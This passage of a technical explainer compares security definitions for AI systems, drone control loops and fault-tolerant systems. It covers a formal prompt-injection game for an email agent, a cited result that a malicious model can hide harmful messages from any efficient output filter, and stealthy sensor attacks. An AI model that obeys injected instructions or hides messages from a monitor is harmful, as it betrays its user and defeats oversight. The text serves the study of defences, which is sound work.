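Villa and colleagues try to give AI systems the same treatment. They describe a system as two procedures: one learns a model from data over several rounds, and the other takes a prompt, some context and the model, and produces a result. Context includes the developer's instructions, retrieved documents and the output of tools, so for the email agent it includes incoming mail. Four flags specify the attacker's knowledge and access:

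- `see_model`: the attacker sees the model, either during training or at the end.
- `inject_learn`: the attacker can replace the data in a training round.
- `inject_infer`: the attacker can choose the context.
- `black_box`: the attacker can query the finished model.

The attacker always chooses the prompt. After training, the system runs once on the attacker's prompt and context, and the attacker wins if the result violates a condition $\varphi$. This condition covers everything the designers want from a result, namely that it be correct, useful and harmless. In one of the paper's examples, an agent summarises unread emails. To satisfy $\varphi$, it must summarise them properly and must not act on instructions in them.

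The attacker gets no credit for failures that would have happened anyway. If the system is guaranteed to give an acceptable result with probability $p$ in the absence of an attack, then

$$\mathrm{Adv} = \Pr[\text{attacker wins}] - (1-p).$$

A system is $\varepsilon$-secure for a given set of flags if no attacker running in polynomial time has an advantage above $\varepsilon$.

This $\varepsilon$ measures how much an attacker raises the probability of failure. Suppose an attacker can make a system fail 30% of the time. If the system otherwise fails 1% of the time, the advantage is 29 percentage points, but if it fails 30% of the time anyway, the advantage is zero. The probability of failure is at most $\varepsilon + (1-p)$, so a claim should give both $\varepsilon$ and $p$. Giving both is especially important because $p$ is defined as the worst case over everyone who can write a prompt and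 context without seeing the model. Taken literally, that includes people who write prompt injections. An agent that obeys every injected instruction then has $p$ close to 0, which leaves an attacker almost no advantage to gain, so the agent counts as almost perfectly secure.

Like the game for drone commands, this one excludes trivial wins. An attacker who can rewrite all the training data could teach the model that elephants can fly and then ask whether they can. A second condition, $\psi$, is applied to the record of the whole game and rules out such wins. The equivalent rule in the drone game took half a sentence, but Villa and colleagues leave $\psi$ unspecified, and it isn't obvious how to define it. Elsewhere they describe an attacker who plants bomb-making instructions in web pages about a Swiss recipe, so that a model trained on them gives the instructions to anyone who asks for the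 recipe. They count this as a real attack, but it has the same structure as the elephant example, and the paper gives no rule that separates the two.

The flags are also only on or off, and nothing limits how many queries the adversary can make or how much data it can poison. A "polynomial time" limit would not help much, because it describes how running time grows with key length, and an email agent has no key length to increase. Concrete limits on time and queries would suit AI systems better.

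Villa and colleagues prove two general results. In one, a "creative" system proposes results and a "boring" one accepts or rejects them, with each responsible for a different part of $\varphi$. The pair's probability of failure is at most the sum of the two systems' probabilities. If an attacker can make one fail at most 2% of the time and the other at most 3%, the pair fails at most 5% of the time. This helps with dividing up work and justifies treating harmlessness separately from helpfulness. But it reduces the security of the combined system to the security of its two component AI systems, and the paper gives no bound for either.

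The other result is negative and more surprising. It concerns a classifier trained on $n$ labelled pictures of cats and dogs, and it assumes strict privacy: an attacker who sees the model can tell which of two versions of any single training example was used with probability at most $\frac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$. Now swap the labels one picture at a time until every cat is a "dog" and every dog is a "cat". Each swap can change the probability of a given answer by at most $2\varepsilon$. After all $n$ swaps, though, a classifier that had learned anything would have to give the opposite answers. It follows that its accuracy is at most

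$$\tfrac{1}{2} + n\varepsilon.$$

If $n$ is 10,000 and $\varepsilon$ is one in a million, the classifier is right at most 51% of the time. So a system cannot keep all its training examples secret to a cryptographic standard and also learn from them. With $\varepsilon$ at one in 10,000, however, the bound is 150%, so the theorem does not rule out learning under weaker privacy protections.

### ARIA's agenda

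The largest organised attempt to build this kind of theory is probably at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Its programme thesis, *Scaling Trust* (2026), is mainly about letting AI agents deal with each other securely. One part, Formal AI Security, starts from the view that AI security is where "pre-cryptographic security once was", without basic definitions of intelligence, alignment or robust communication. The *Scaling Trust Call for proposals* (2026) adds that without such definitions "we can only empirically observe failure".

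In the thesis, ARIA calls for security games, proofs of defences against prompt injection, and results on what is impossible. Where a cryptographer limits an attacker's computing time, ARIA suggests limiting the attacker's planning depth, sampling budget, the fidelity of its model of the world, or the size of the AI model it uses. A claim for the email agent might then be that no attacker who plans at most 20 steps ahead and generates at most 10,000 candidate messages can extract the mailbox with probability above one in a million.

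A sampling budget is easy to count and resembles $q$, the query limit in concrete security. The other measures look much harder to use. The attackers that Kurakin and colleagues compared had equal numbers of queries but very unequal success, so something besides queries must also be limited. Model size is a poor candidate, because a small recent model can be more capable than a large old one. Planning depth and world-model fidelity may be closer to what matters, but there is no agreed way to measure them in a system whose designer is trying to hide them.

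The programme has £49.8 million in total. The call offered £2–3 million for each of three research centres, one of them in Formal AI Security, and £100,000–300,000 for smaller projects, with contracts due by 12 June 2026. ARIA had already funded 14 short exploratory projects between December 2025 and February 2026. The list on ARIA's *Scaling Trust* discovery page includes work by Kiran Gopinathan at Basis AI on formally verified coordination between agents and by Martti Karvonen at University College London on mathematical foundations for cryptographic trust. It marks all 14 projects as completed but gives no results.

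ARIA has since funded projects from the main call. According to its *Scaling Trust* funding page, it is still inviting applications for research centres and for work on subjects including Formal AI Security. The programme will also include an Arena, where contestants try to make each other's agents break their security policies. ARIA once hoped to open the Arena in 2026 and now expects to open it in early 2027. It has not announced a security proof for an AI agent, but the grants are only months old.

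### What AI security still lacks

There is no agreed hard problem to which the security of an AI system could reduce. People and programs regularly find texts that make a model disobey its user, which rules out the obvious candidate, the problem of finding such a text. Even if a new model resisted for a while, the evidence would not accumulate as it does in cryptography. NIST, the US standards institute, spends years on each of its competitions for new cryptographic standards. Fluri and colleagues count 47 entrants with known practical breaks, almost all of which were eliminated in the first two rounds. The survivors then stay in use for decades while researchers continue to attack them. An AI company replaces its model within months, and nobody knows how far a failed attack on the old model is evidence about the new one's security.

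Cryptographic hardness has sometimes helped the attacker when researchers have applied it to language models. Villa and colleagues discuss a 2025 result by Ball, Gluch, Goldwasser and others on filters that check a model's output. If certain cryptographic problems are hard, a malicious model can hide harmful messages in its answers so well that no efficient filter can tell it from an honest model. Villa and colleagues reply that such a model would already violate their requirement that a model behave correctly when it is not under attack. This is true, but the user would still need a way to detect the violation.

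AI systems also tend to lack a fresh secret. In the game for drone commands, the challenger picks the key at random, so no attack program can contain the answer in advance. A language model's parameters, however, are the same for every attacker. If some email makes the agent hand over the mailbox, a very short program can print that email with no planning depth and almost no computing time. Limiting the attacker's intelligence makes such an email harder to find, but doesn't stop the attacker from using one that somebody has posted online.

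Cryptographers encountered this difficulty with hash functions, which compress long inputs into short strings. Two inputs with the same output must exist, so a program that prints such a pair must exist too, even if nobody knows what it is. In 2006 Rogaway suggested stating theorems about hash functions as explicit methods for turning an attack on a protocol into a pair of inputs with the same output. The claim is then about what people know how to find. A similar approach might work for AI, but it would still need a problem that people have tried and failed to solve.

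The last thing missing is a clear winning condition. Villa and colleagues say that $\varphi$ is "not implementable", meaning that no program can compute it. In their example, someone asks an assistant when their next meeting is, and it answers that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. Without a program that recognises a good answer, the challenger cannot decide who won, so the game cannot be run the way Fluri and colleagues run theirs. People can judge individual cases but will disagree about some, and a bound of one in a million means little if they disagree about one case in fifty.

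Narrower properties are easier to check, though even the email agent's is awkward. A program can easily check whether the user has approved an address, but not whether a message reveals the contents of the mailbox, since the agent might paraphrase an email or reveal it by answering an innocent question. If the sending function refuses every unapproved address, the agent can no longer reply to strangers, but a program can check whether the attacker has won.

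## How can an attacker on a control loop be described in numbers?

An attacker has won against the delivery drone if it strays more than 3 metres from its route, which is easier to check than an attacker's success against most AI systems. Engineers also have equations for how the drone responds to its motors, so they can often calculate the worst an attacker could do instead of searching for attacks.

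The equations describe a loop. The plant is the physical thing being controlled, here the drone's body and motors. Sensors measure parts of its state, such as its position. An estimator predicts the next measurement from its previous estimate and the motor commands, then moves the estimate part of the way towards the actual measurement. The controller uses the estimate to choose the next commands. Engineers call the gap between measurement and prediction the residual, and add an alarm that sounds when it gets too large.

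The usual model is linear. With $x_k$ for the state at step $k$, $u_k$ for the commands and $y_k$ for the measurements,

$$x_{k+1} = Ax_k + Bu_k + w_k, \qquad y_k = Cx_k + v_k.$$

The matrix $A$ describes how the plant moves by itself, $B$ how it responds to commands, and $C$ what the sensors measure. The terms $w_k$ and $v_k$ are random disturbances, such as gusts and sensor noise. Engineers used residual alarms to find broken parts long before anyone used them to detect attackers. Unlike a broken sensor, an attacker tries to make the readings believable.

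### What the attacker knows, reads and changes

Teixeira, Shames and colleagues (2012), in *A Secure Control Framework for Resource-Limited Adversaries*, place attackers in an "attack space" with three axes:

- Model knowledge is what the attacker knows in advance about the plant, the controller and the alarm.
- Disclosure resources are the sensor and command channels that the attacker can read.
- Disruption resources are the channels that the attacker can change, plus any physical access to the plant.

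This splits the "access" part of an adversary model in two. An eavesdropper who can only read does no direct damage, but the recordings may be useful later.

The attacker's behaviour is then a function,

$$a_k = g(\mathcal{K}, \mathcal{I}_k),$$

where $\mathcal{K}$ is the attacker's model knowledge, $\mathcal{I}_k$ is everything they have read up to step $k$, and $a_k$ is the change they make at that step. An attacker who reads nothing has to plan the whole sequence beforehand.

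The alarm sounds when the residual $r_k$ satisfies

$$\|r_k\| \ge \delta_r + \delta_\alpha.$$

Here $\delta_r$ bounds the average residual in normal operation, and the operator picks the margin $\delta_\alpha$ to keep false alarms below some rate. An attack is stealthy if the residual stays under this threshold throughout. Harm occurs when $x_k$ leaves a safe set $\mathcal{S}_x$, which for the drone is every position within 3 metres of the route. The attacker succeeds by driving $x_k$ out of $\mathcal{S}_x$ without setting off the alarm.

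Five well-known attacks need quite different resources:

| Attack | Method | Knowledge | Reads | Changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Block messages | None | Nothing | Whichever channels the attacker can block |
| Replay | Record normal readings and play them back, perhaps while damaging the plant by hand | None for the replay itself | The channels to replay | The same channels |
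| Zero-dynamics | Send commands whose effects cancel out at the sensors | Exact model of the plant | Nothing | All commands |
| Bias injection | Slowly introduce a constant error | How the plant and the residual settle under a constant error | Nothing | Some commands or readings |
| Covert | Change the commands and hide the effect | Everything | All channels | All channels |

*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes a covert attack, in which the attacker adds a signal to the commands, uses a model of the plant to calculate how this will change the readings, and subtracts that change before the readings reach the controller. The alarm then receives the same readings as in a flight with no attack. If the model is perfect, the attack is provably undetectable and there is no limit to the damage.

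A zero-dynamics attack gets a similar result with less access, but only on plants where a sequence of commands, $a_k = \nu^k a_0$, moves the hidden part of the state while leaving every measurement almost unchanged. The plant determines $\nu$. If $|\nu|$ is below 1, the attack fades, but if $\nu$ is 1.1, a hidden error of 1 millimetre grows to nearly 14 metres in 100 steps. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the controller or the alarm.

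Neither a replay attacker nor a zero-dynamics attacker has all the other's resources, so the designer has to deal with each separately.

### Four attacks on a set of water tanks

Teixeira and colleagues staged all of these attacks except the covert one on a laboratory rig with four connected water tanks, two pumps and two level sensors. A remote computer controlled the pumps over a wireless network. Water levels ran from 0 to 30, and the state was unsafe if any tank emptied or overflowed. The alarm threshold was 0.40, the sum of 0.15 for normal operation and a margin of 0.25 chosen for illustration.

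The denial-of-service attack blocked each sensor message with 90% probability, and the controller reused the last reading it had received. The residual rose but stayed below the threshold, and the water levels hardly changed. The test was mild because the controller was holding the levels constant, so an old reading was nearly as good as a new one.

In the replay attack, the attacker wanted to steal water from tank 4. They began replaying old readings from one sensor at about 90 seconds, opened the tap at 100 seconds, emptied the tank and closed the tap at 180 seconds. The replay continued until about 280 seconds, when the levels had recovered, and the alarm never sounded. The attacker had to know enough about the plumbing to steal water where only the replayed sensor would detect the loss.

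The zero-dynamics attack started at 30 seconds and emptied tank 3 by 55 seconds. Soon afterwards one pump reached its limit, so the commands no longer cancelled out at the sensors. The residual then exceeded the threshold and set off the alarm, after the tank had already emptied.

For the bias injection, the attacker falsified one pump command and one sensor reading, starting at about 70 seconds. The false command settled at 2.15 above the true one and the false reading at 9.42 below. Both errors were large compared with the threshold of 0.40, but the attacker had calculated them together so that they largely cancelled in the residual. Tank 4 overflowed at about 225 seconds with no alarm.

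Three of the four attacks therefore reached an unsafe state before any alarm. The timings belong to one rig with one threshold, but the calculation behind the bias attack applies to any linear loop. It finds the constant error that moves the plant furthest while keeping the settled residual within the margin, and the resulting displacement is

$$\sqrt{\lambda^*}\,\delta_\alpha,$$

where $\lambda^*$ is a number that the engineer can compute from the model. Halving the margin halves the worst displacement, at the price of more false alarms. If some constant error moves the plant without affecting the residual at all, the worst displacement is infinite and no margin will help.

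Anand and colleagues review many such calculations, which they call impact metrics. Each has the form

$$\sup_a\; J(a) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_D(r) \le \tau,$$

where $J$ measures the damage, $f_D$ is the alarm's test and $\tau$ is its threshold. They also cover resource metrics, which count how many channels an attacker must corrupt to stay hidden. In a standard 14-node model of a power grid, somebody who corrupts one of the five generators needs between 2 and 6 further actuators to leave no trace in the residual, depending on the generator. Anand and colleagues treat a low count as a sign that an attack is likely. This is a rough guide at best, since a single break-in may give the attacker several channels at once, and the count can change drastically when the grid's configuration does.

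### How far can the drone drift before the alarm sounds?

The drone's case is simple enough to work out by hand. Take only its sideways position, with no wind and no sensor noise, and suppose the attacker chooses the position reading that reaches the estimator. This is a stronger attacker than one who controls two sensors out of five. The estimator corrects its estimate by 0.2 of the residual, and the alarm sounds if the residual exceeds 0.5 metres. The attack goes like this:

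1. The drone is on its route and the estimator predicts a reading of 0. The attacker supplies a reading of 0.5 metres to the right. The residual is 0.5, so there is no alarm, and the estimate moves 0.1 metres to the right.
2. The controller corrects this imaginary error by steering 0.1 metres to the left. The drone is now 0.1 metres left of its route, while the estimator predicts that it is back on it.
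3. The attacker supplies the same reading again, which is now 0.6 metres from the truth, and the drone moves another 0.1 metres to the left.

The drone passes the 3-metre limit on the 31st step and is 10 metres off its route after 100 steps. The last false reading is 10.4 metres from the true value, but the alarm only compares it with a prediction that earlier false readings have corrupted.

An alarm that looks at many residuals together can do much better. One common type, the cumulative sum or CUSUM test, keeps a running total

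$$S_{k+1} = \max(0,\; S_k + r_k - b)$$

and sounds when $S$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$, with a second total for residuals in the opposite direction. Let $b$ be 0.1 metres and $\tau$ be 1 metre. An attacker who keeps the residual at 0.5 adds 0.4 to the total at each step and sets off the alarm on the third. To stay hidden for $N$ steps, the attacker must keep the sum of the residuals to at most $\tau + Nb$, which is 11 metres for 100 steps. The estimator passes on 0.2 of that, or 2.2 metres. Another option is to add up the residuals in a moving window. If the limits below apply in addition to the 0.5-metre limit on each residual, a stealthy attacker can achieve the following:

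| Added rule | Drift in 100 steps | Step on which the drone passes 3 metres |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 m | 31 |
| Last 10 residuals may total at most 2 m | 4 m | 73 |
| CUSUM with $b$ = 0.1 m and $\tau$ = 1 m | 2.2 m | 141 |

With no noise, the designer could set $b$ to zero, and the attacker could never move the drone more than 0.2 metres. In real flight, noise would add up if $b$ were zero and soon set off the alarm, so $b$ has to be positive. A patient attacker can use that allowance at every step, so the 3-metre claim has to state the length of the flight, here at most 140 steps.

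The description also has to cover attackers who set off the alarm. Research on stealthy attacks usually assumes that the operator can deal with a detected attacker. A drone over a city may have no good way to do so, since it still needs a position estimate to land. An attacker who wants the drone out of the sky may be willing to trigger the alarm.

The drift has no limit because a drone that has moved sideways stays there. In other plants errors die away, and if a tenth of any error disappeared at each step, the attack in the example could never shift the estimate by more than $0.1/(1-0.9) = 1$ metre. Engineers describe this by the eigenvalues of $A$, the factors by which disturbances grow or shrink at each step. For the drone's position, the factor is 1. *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) proves that when the factor has size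 1, the accumulated effect of a constant bias can grow without bound relative to the shift it causes in the alarm signal, with no rise in the false-alarm rate. *Plant Equivalent Controller Realizations for Attack-Resilient Cyber-Physical Systems* (2025), which is about finding controllers that better withstand a stealthy attacker with full knowledge, covers only systems in which the estimation error stays bounded under such attacks, so it excludes the drone in this example.

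### Stealth against every possible alarm

These limits hold only for the alarm the designer has installed. An attack that evades one detection rule may be easy to detect with another. If the drone's normal residuals follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, a residual as large as 0.5 metres occurs by chance about once in 1.7 million steps, but the attack above produces 100 of them in a row.

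Bai, Pasqualetti and Gupta (2017), in *Data-Injection Attacks in Stochastic Control Systems*, therefore define stealth against any statistical test the operator might apply to the measurements, rather than against a particular alarm. An attack is strictly stealthy if no test is more likely to raise an alarm during the attack than without it. It is $\epsilon$-stealthy if, for any test that keeps its chance of missing the attack below a fixed level, the probability of a false alarm falls no faster than about $e^{-\epsilon k}$ as the number of steps $k$ grows. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, $e^{-\epsilon k}$ is about 37% after 100 steps and 1 in 22,000 after 1,000, although the formula describes only long-run behaviour.

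This definition comes down to a statistical distance, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, between the measurements under attack, $\tilde{y}$, and the normal ones, $y$:

$$D(\tilde{y}\,\|\,y) = \mathbb{E}_{\tilde{y}}\!\left[\log \frac{f_{\tilde{y}}}{f_y}\right].$$

The $f$ terms are the probability densities of the two signals, and $D$ is zero only if the signals have the same distribution. An $\epsilon$-stealthy attacker must keep the average divergence per step at or below $\epsilon$, so $\epsilon$ limits the attacker just as a cap on the number of attacked sensors would.

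Bai and colleagues then calculate how much damage this budget buys. For a plant with one sensor, take the mean squared error in the estimator's prediction of the measurement and divide it by the normal variance of the residual. An $\epsilon$-stealthy attacker can increase this ratio by at most $\bar\delta(\epsilon) - 1$, where $\bar\delta$ solves

$$\bar\delta(\epsilon) = 2\epsilon + 1 + \log \bar\delta(\epsilon).$$

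For $\epsilon = 0.01$ the increase is about 0.21, and for small $\epsilon$ it is roughly $2\sqrt{\epsilon}$, so an attacker who cuts $\epsilon$ to a quarter to be stealthier still does about half the damage. On many plants the bound is exact, and the best attack makes the residual look like ordinary noise with a slightly larger variance. The attacker must know the controller's commands to carry out this attack, but gains nothing from also reading the plant's state.

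With $\epsilon = 0$ the formula allows no damage at all. Covert attacks show that this isn't true of every attacker, because the result depends on the adversary model. Bai and colleagues let the attacker change commands but not readings, and they assume a linear plant with Gaussian noise and no zero dynamics. Under those assumptions a strictly stealthy attacker can't mislead the estimator, but the result doesn't cover an attacker who falsifies the drone's position reading.

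Counting divergence per step also lets the total keep growing, so the operator may eventually detect an attack that counts as stealthy. *Resiliency of Nonlinear Control Systems to Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2022) points out this problem and instead caps the total divergence for all time at $\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon^2}$, so no test can ever beat guessing by more than $\epsilon$. *Attacks on Perception-Based Control Systems* (2022) uses the same stricter definition of stealth for systems that steer by camera images or similar data.

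The choice matters a good deal for the drone. Suppose the attacker shifts each residual by a constant $m$, and the normal residuals are independent with standard deviation $\sigma$. The divergence after $N$ steps is $Nm^2/2\sigma^2$ and the drift is $0.2Nm$, so a total divergence of $D$ buys a drift of

$$0.2\,\sigma\sqrt{2DN}.$$

With $\sigma$ at 0.1 metres and an allowance of 0.01 per step, the drone drifts 28 centimetres in 100 steps and 2.8 metres in 1,000. If 0.01 is the allowance for the whole flight, which corresponds to $\epsilon = 0.1$ in the stricter definition, the drifts are about 3 and 9 centimetres. The drift is still unbounded, but the attacker would need more than a million steps to reach 3 metres. These distances are far smaller than the 10 metres in the example because this attacker has to hide from every test, including one designed to detect this attack.

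### Attacks on learned controllers

The same idea works for agents that learn by trial and error and have no matrices for an engineer to inspect. In *Illusory Attacks*, Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022) let an attacker change what such an agent observes, but limit the divergence between the agent's sequences of observations and actions with and without the attack. They call an attack with zero divergence a perfect illusory attack.

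Their smallest example has one step and two possible situations, with probabilities of 1/3 and 2/3. An attacker who always reports the wrong situation cuts the agent's average reward from 1 to 0, but over many episodes the agent sees the rarer situation twice as often as it should. The attacker can avoid this skew by always lying in the rarer situation and lying half the time in the more common one. The agent then sees both situations at their normal frequencies, but its average reward still drops to 1/6.

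Longer tasks need a more elaborate illusion. In CartPole, one of the test environments, the agent moves a cart to keep a pole balanced. The perfect attack first shows the agent a mirror image of the real starting position. It then simulates how the mirrored pole would respond to the agent's moves, and shows the agent this simulation while the real pole falls over. This closely resembles a covert attack, which also needs an accurate model of the plant.

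Franzmeyer and colleagues also trained attackers with a small nonzero allowance, on CartPole and three other simulated control tasks. They gave the agent a learned anomaly detector with a CUSUM rule, tuned to raise a false alarm in 3% of normal episodes. It caught earlier kinds of attack nearly every time but rarely caught the illusory ones. When episodes with a detected attack are counted as zero damage, the illusory attacks did the most damage on average. However, the researchers had set the allowance to suit this detector's sensitivity, so a better detector would presumably catch more of them.

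Ten people who watched videos flagged the earlier attacks as suspicious with high accuracy, but flagged illusory attacks about as often as normal behaviour. Ten people are too few to establish that illusory attacks and normal behaviour are flagged at the same rate.

Making the agent more robust was not a good substitute for detection. Randomised smoothing, a standard method, improved performance under attack by 61% on average when the attacker could make only small changes to the observations, but by only 15% when the changes could be four times as large.

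### Better alarms and secret filters

Some recent work tries to improve the alarm. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) notes that the conventional residual test is sensitive to faults because they disturb the residual's usual bell-curve distribution. Stealthy attacks can avoid doing so, and the paper treats detecting them as a separate task. According to *Analysis, detection and control of secure and safe cyber-physical control systems* (2026), an alarm based on a residual for the plant's inputs is more capable than one based on the usual output residual. Monitoring more of the loop should make it harder for an attacker who controls part of it to avoid detection, but a covert attacker with a perfect model and access to every channel can still keep all the signals consistent with one another.

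Keeping the model secret probably would not prevent this. The attacker in *Model-Free Generative Stealthy Attacks on Safety-Critical Vehicle Cyber-Physical Systems* has no model of the vehicle and uses machine learning to generate the false signals. The paper explains that a residual alarm checks whether the measurements are consistent with each other in the way the estimator expects, and does not verify the vehicle's exact physical parameters. The attacker therefore only needs to learn what consistent measurements look like.

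A secret that the designer can change is more promising, as Kerckhoffs argued for ciphers. In multiplicative watermarking, described by Anand and colleagues, a secret filter alters the measurements before transmission and the controller applies the inverse filter on arrival, so the two cancel out in normal operation. A covert attacker who doesn't know the filter will subtract the wrong amount from the transmitted signal when trying to hide the effect of false commands, which leaves a trace in the residual.

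Cryptographic tags like those on the drone's commands would also stop an attacker from changing readings in transit, but Anand and colleagues warn that cryptographic methods can introduce delays and rounding errors, which may destabilise a fast control loop. Neither tags nor watermarks help if the sensor itself produces a false measurement. For example, a satellite receiver that picks up a fake signal will put a valid tag on the wrong position.

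## What can be guaranteed when the attacker controls some of the parts?

If a drone's satellite receiver accepts a fake signal, the other sensors can outvote it, provided there are enough of them. Guarantees of this kind usually limit only how many parts the attacker controls. Those parts may do anything, including sending different false data to different parts of the system. Computer scientists call this kind of arbitrary behavior a Byzantine fault.

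### Three generals and one traitor

The name comes from *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, by Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982). They imagine generals camped around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger. Some of the generals may be traitors. A commander tells his lieutenants to attack or retreat. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he gave.

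With one commander and two lieutenants, a single traitor makes this impossible. Consider what Lieutenant A hears in two situations:

- The commander is loyal and orders both lieutenants to attack. Lieutenant B is a traitor and tells A that his own order was to retreat.
- The commander is a traitor. He orders A to attack and B to retreat, and B truthfully tells A so.

A receives the same messages whether the commander is loyal or the traitor. He has to attack if the commander is loyal, so he must also attack if the commander is the traitor. By the same reasoning B, who was ordered to retreat, must retreat, and the two loyal lieutenants then do opposite things.

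More generals don't help unless there are enough of them. Suppose six generals had a method that withstood two traitors. Three generals could then use it by each playing the parts of two of the six. One traitor among the three would control only two of the six parts, so the three would have a method that withstands one traitor, which is impossible. In general, $n$ parts can withstand $f$ liars only if

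$$n \ge 3f + 1.$$

The same limit applies to rough agreement. Lamport and colleagues prove it for generals who only need to attack within ten minutes of each other.

Four generals can withstand one traitor by adding a round of messages, in which the lieutenants tell each other what order they heard and each follows the majority. If one lieutenant is a traitor, each loyal lieutenant still gets the true order from both the commander and the other loyal lieutenant, which outvotes the traitor's lie. A traitorous commander can send three different orders, but every lieutenant then has the same three reports and so makes the same choice. Withstanding two traitors takes seven generals and three rounds, and the last round alone can take 120 messages.

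In a computer, the commander might be a sensor and the lieutenants the processors that read it. Suppose the drone has three flight computers that vote on every motor command. The vote works only if the non-faulty computers start from the same reading. Even if they are all wired to the same sensor, a fault in it can put a borderline voltage on the wire that one computer reads as 0 and another as 1. The computers therefore have to exchange their readings. One sensor and three computers make four parts, the minimum needed to withstand one fault.

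### What signatures change

The traitors succeed because they can misreport what others told them. Digital signatures prevent this because anyone can check them and only the signer can produce them. If the commander gives conflicting orders, the lieutenants forward them to each other and see two different orders with his signature. They then know he is the traitor and can fall back on a default they agreed on beforehand. Three generals can now withstand one traitor, and Lamport and colleagues extend the method to any number of traitors.

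With "any number" of corrupted parts, the guarantee is only that the loyal parts will all act on the same value, which may be false. If a corrupted sensor signs one false position and sends it to everyone, the loyal parts will all agree on that position.

Even with signatures, the guarantee also depends on timing. A lieutenant must know when to stop waiting, so messages must arrive within a known time and the generals' clocks must roughly agree. Without synchronised clocks or something equivalent, no method works, even if the traitors do nothing worse than stay silent. An attacker who can delay radio messages may therefore break the guarantee without controlling any of the parts.

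### Recovering the state from lying sensors

A single computer that reads several sensors has an easier task than the generals, because each sensor reports only to that computer and can't send conflicting reports to different listeners. This is why five sensors were enough in the median argument for the drone's altitude when two were compromised, whereas seven generals would be needed to withstand two traitors. The argument extends to the drone's whole position if the computer takes a separate median in each of the three directions. If uncompromised sensors are never wrong by more than 1 metre in any of these directions, the estimate is within $\sqrt{3} \approx 1.73$ metres of the true position, which leaves 1.27 of the promised 3 metres for wind and imperfect steering.

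An attacker who controls three of the five sensors can send the drone anywhere. If all three report a position 10 metres to the right of the true one, the median is also 10 metres too far right, and the drone steers 10 metres to the left. To avoid detection, though, the false readings have to fit the way a drone moves. If all five sensors agreed at take-off and three of them later jump 10 metres in a single step, the computer can work out which three are false. It can't do this if the three are already 10 metres off when it starts receiving readings, or if they drift slowly enough to look like the effect of wind.

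In many plants the sensors measure different things, so the estimator can't take a median of their readings. *Secure estimation and control for cyber-physical systems under adversarial attacks* (Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi, 2012) studies this case for linear plants. The attacker controls a limited, fixed set of sensors, unknown to the estimator, and can make them report any values, however large. *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks* (Shoukry and Tabuada, 2013) gives a condition for tolerating $s$ corrupted sensors. A plant is observable if its sensor readings over time are enough to determine its state. The true state can be recovered exactly if and only if the plant stays observable after any $2s$ sensors are removed.

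The 2 is there because there must never be two believable explanations of the same data. Let $\mathcal{O}x$ be the readings that state $x$ would produce, and $E$ the attacker's changes to them. If another state $x'$ with other changes $E'$ gives the same data, then

$$\mathcal{O}x + E = \mathcal{O}x' + E', \quad\text{so}\quad \mathcal{O}(x - x') = E' - E.$$

Each set of changes affects at most $s$ sensors, so the right-hand side is zero for all but at most $2s$ sensors. The remaining sensors give the same readings for $x$ and $x'$. If the plant is observable from those sensors alone, $x$ and $x'$ must be the same state.

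Suppose instead that removing some $2s$ sensors makes two states, $x$ and $x'$, look identical. If the true state is $x$, the attacker can make half of those sensors report what they would report in $x'$, while the other half correctly report $x$. As in Lieutenant A's case, nobody can tell which reports are false.

The number of sensors alone therefore does not determine how many corrupted ones a system can withstand. Suppose the computer needs the drone's position and speed. One position sensor is sufficient, since successive readings also give the speed, so a drone with five of them can lose any four and withstand two corrupted sensors. If the manufacturer replaces two of the five with speed sensors, losing four could remove all three position sensors, and the computer could not determine where the drone is. This drone can withstand only one corrupted sensor. If two position sensors were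 corrupted, they could both report a point 10 metres to the right of the true position while the third reported correctly, and the speed readings would be consistent with both positions.

No plant can withstand the corruption of half or more of its sensors, since removing twice that number leaves none. *A secure state estimation algorithm for nonlinear systems under sensor attacks* (2020) also requires more than twice as many sensors as corrupted ones, so the limit remains for nonlinear plants. A better controller doesn't remove it either, because Fawzi and colleagues show that if any controller can keep the plant stable despite the attack, the state can also be recovered.

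Checking the condition can be hard. With five sensors, two of them compromised, there are only five sets of four to remove, but with 100 sensors, ten of them compromised, there are about $5 \times 10^{20}$ sets of 20. *Observability Robustness under Sensor Failures* (2018) proves that the problem is NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every large plant. Exact recovery also assumes no noise, as *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015) points out. With noise, a compromised sensor can shift the estimate a little while staying within the range of uncompromised readings, much as a stealthy attacker stays below an alarm threshold.

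These results put different prices on withstanding $f$ liars:

| Task | Parts needed | For two liars |
|---|---|---|
| One computer estimates the state, and any one sensor would be enough if honest | $2f+1$ sensors | 5 |
| Several parts agree on a value, without signatures | $3f+1$ | 7 |
| Several parts agree on a value, with signatures | $f+2$ | 4 |

With signatures and fewer than $f+2$ parts, there may be only one honest part left, which has nobody to agree with.

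### A helicopter with a hacked camera

Voting doesn't help when a system has only one copy of a part. A drone may have a single flight controller that shares a computer with camera software nobody has checked carefully. The designer can try to isolate the camera software so that an attacker who takes it over can't reach anything else. In this case, the attacker's budget is a list of the parts the attacker may control.

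The best-known test of isolation took place under High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme that DARPA, the US military's research agency, began in 2012. The programme included Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Engineers rebuilt some of its software on seL4, a small operating-system kernel. The kernel controls which programs can use which memory and devices, and here it kept programs in separate partitions. In 2015 a team of professional hackers were given control of one partition and six weeks to attack from it. They failed to break out of the partition or disrupt the rest of the helicopter.

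The evidence for seL4's security also includes a proof, which matters because another team might succeed where the first one failed. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues published a machine-checked proof that seL4's roughly 8,700 lines of C code do exactly what a mathematical specification requires. This rules out many bugs that hackers normally rely on, such as writing past the end of a block of memory. Later proofs showed that in a correctly configured system, a program can't change or read data without permission, and that for some processors the compiled machine code matches the C code.

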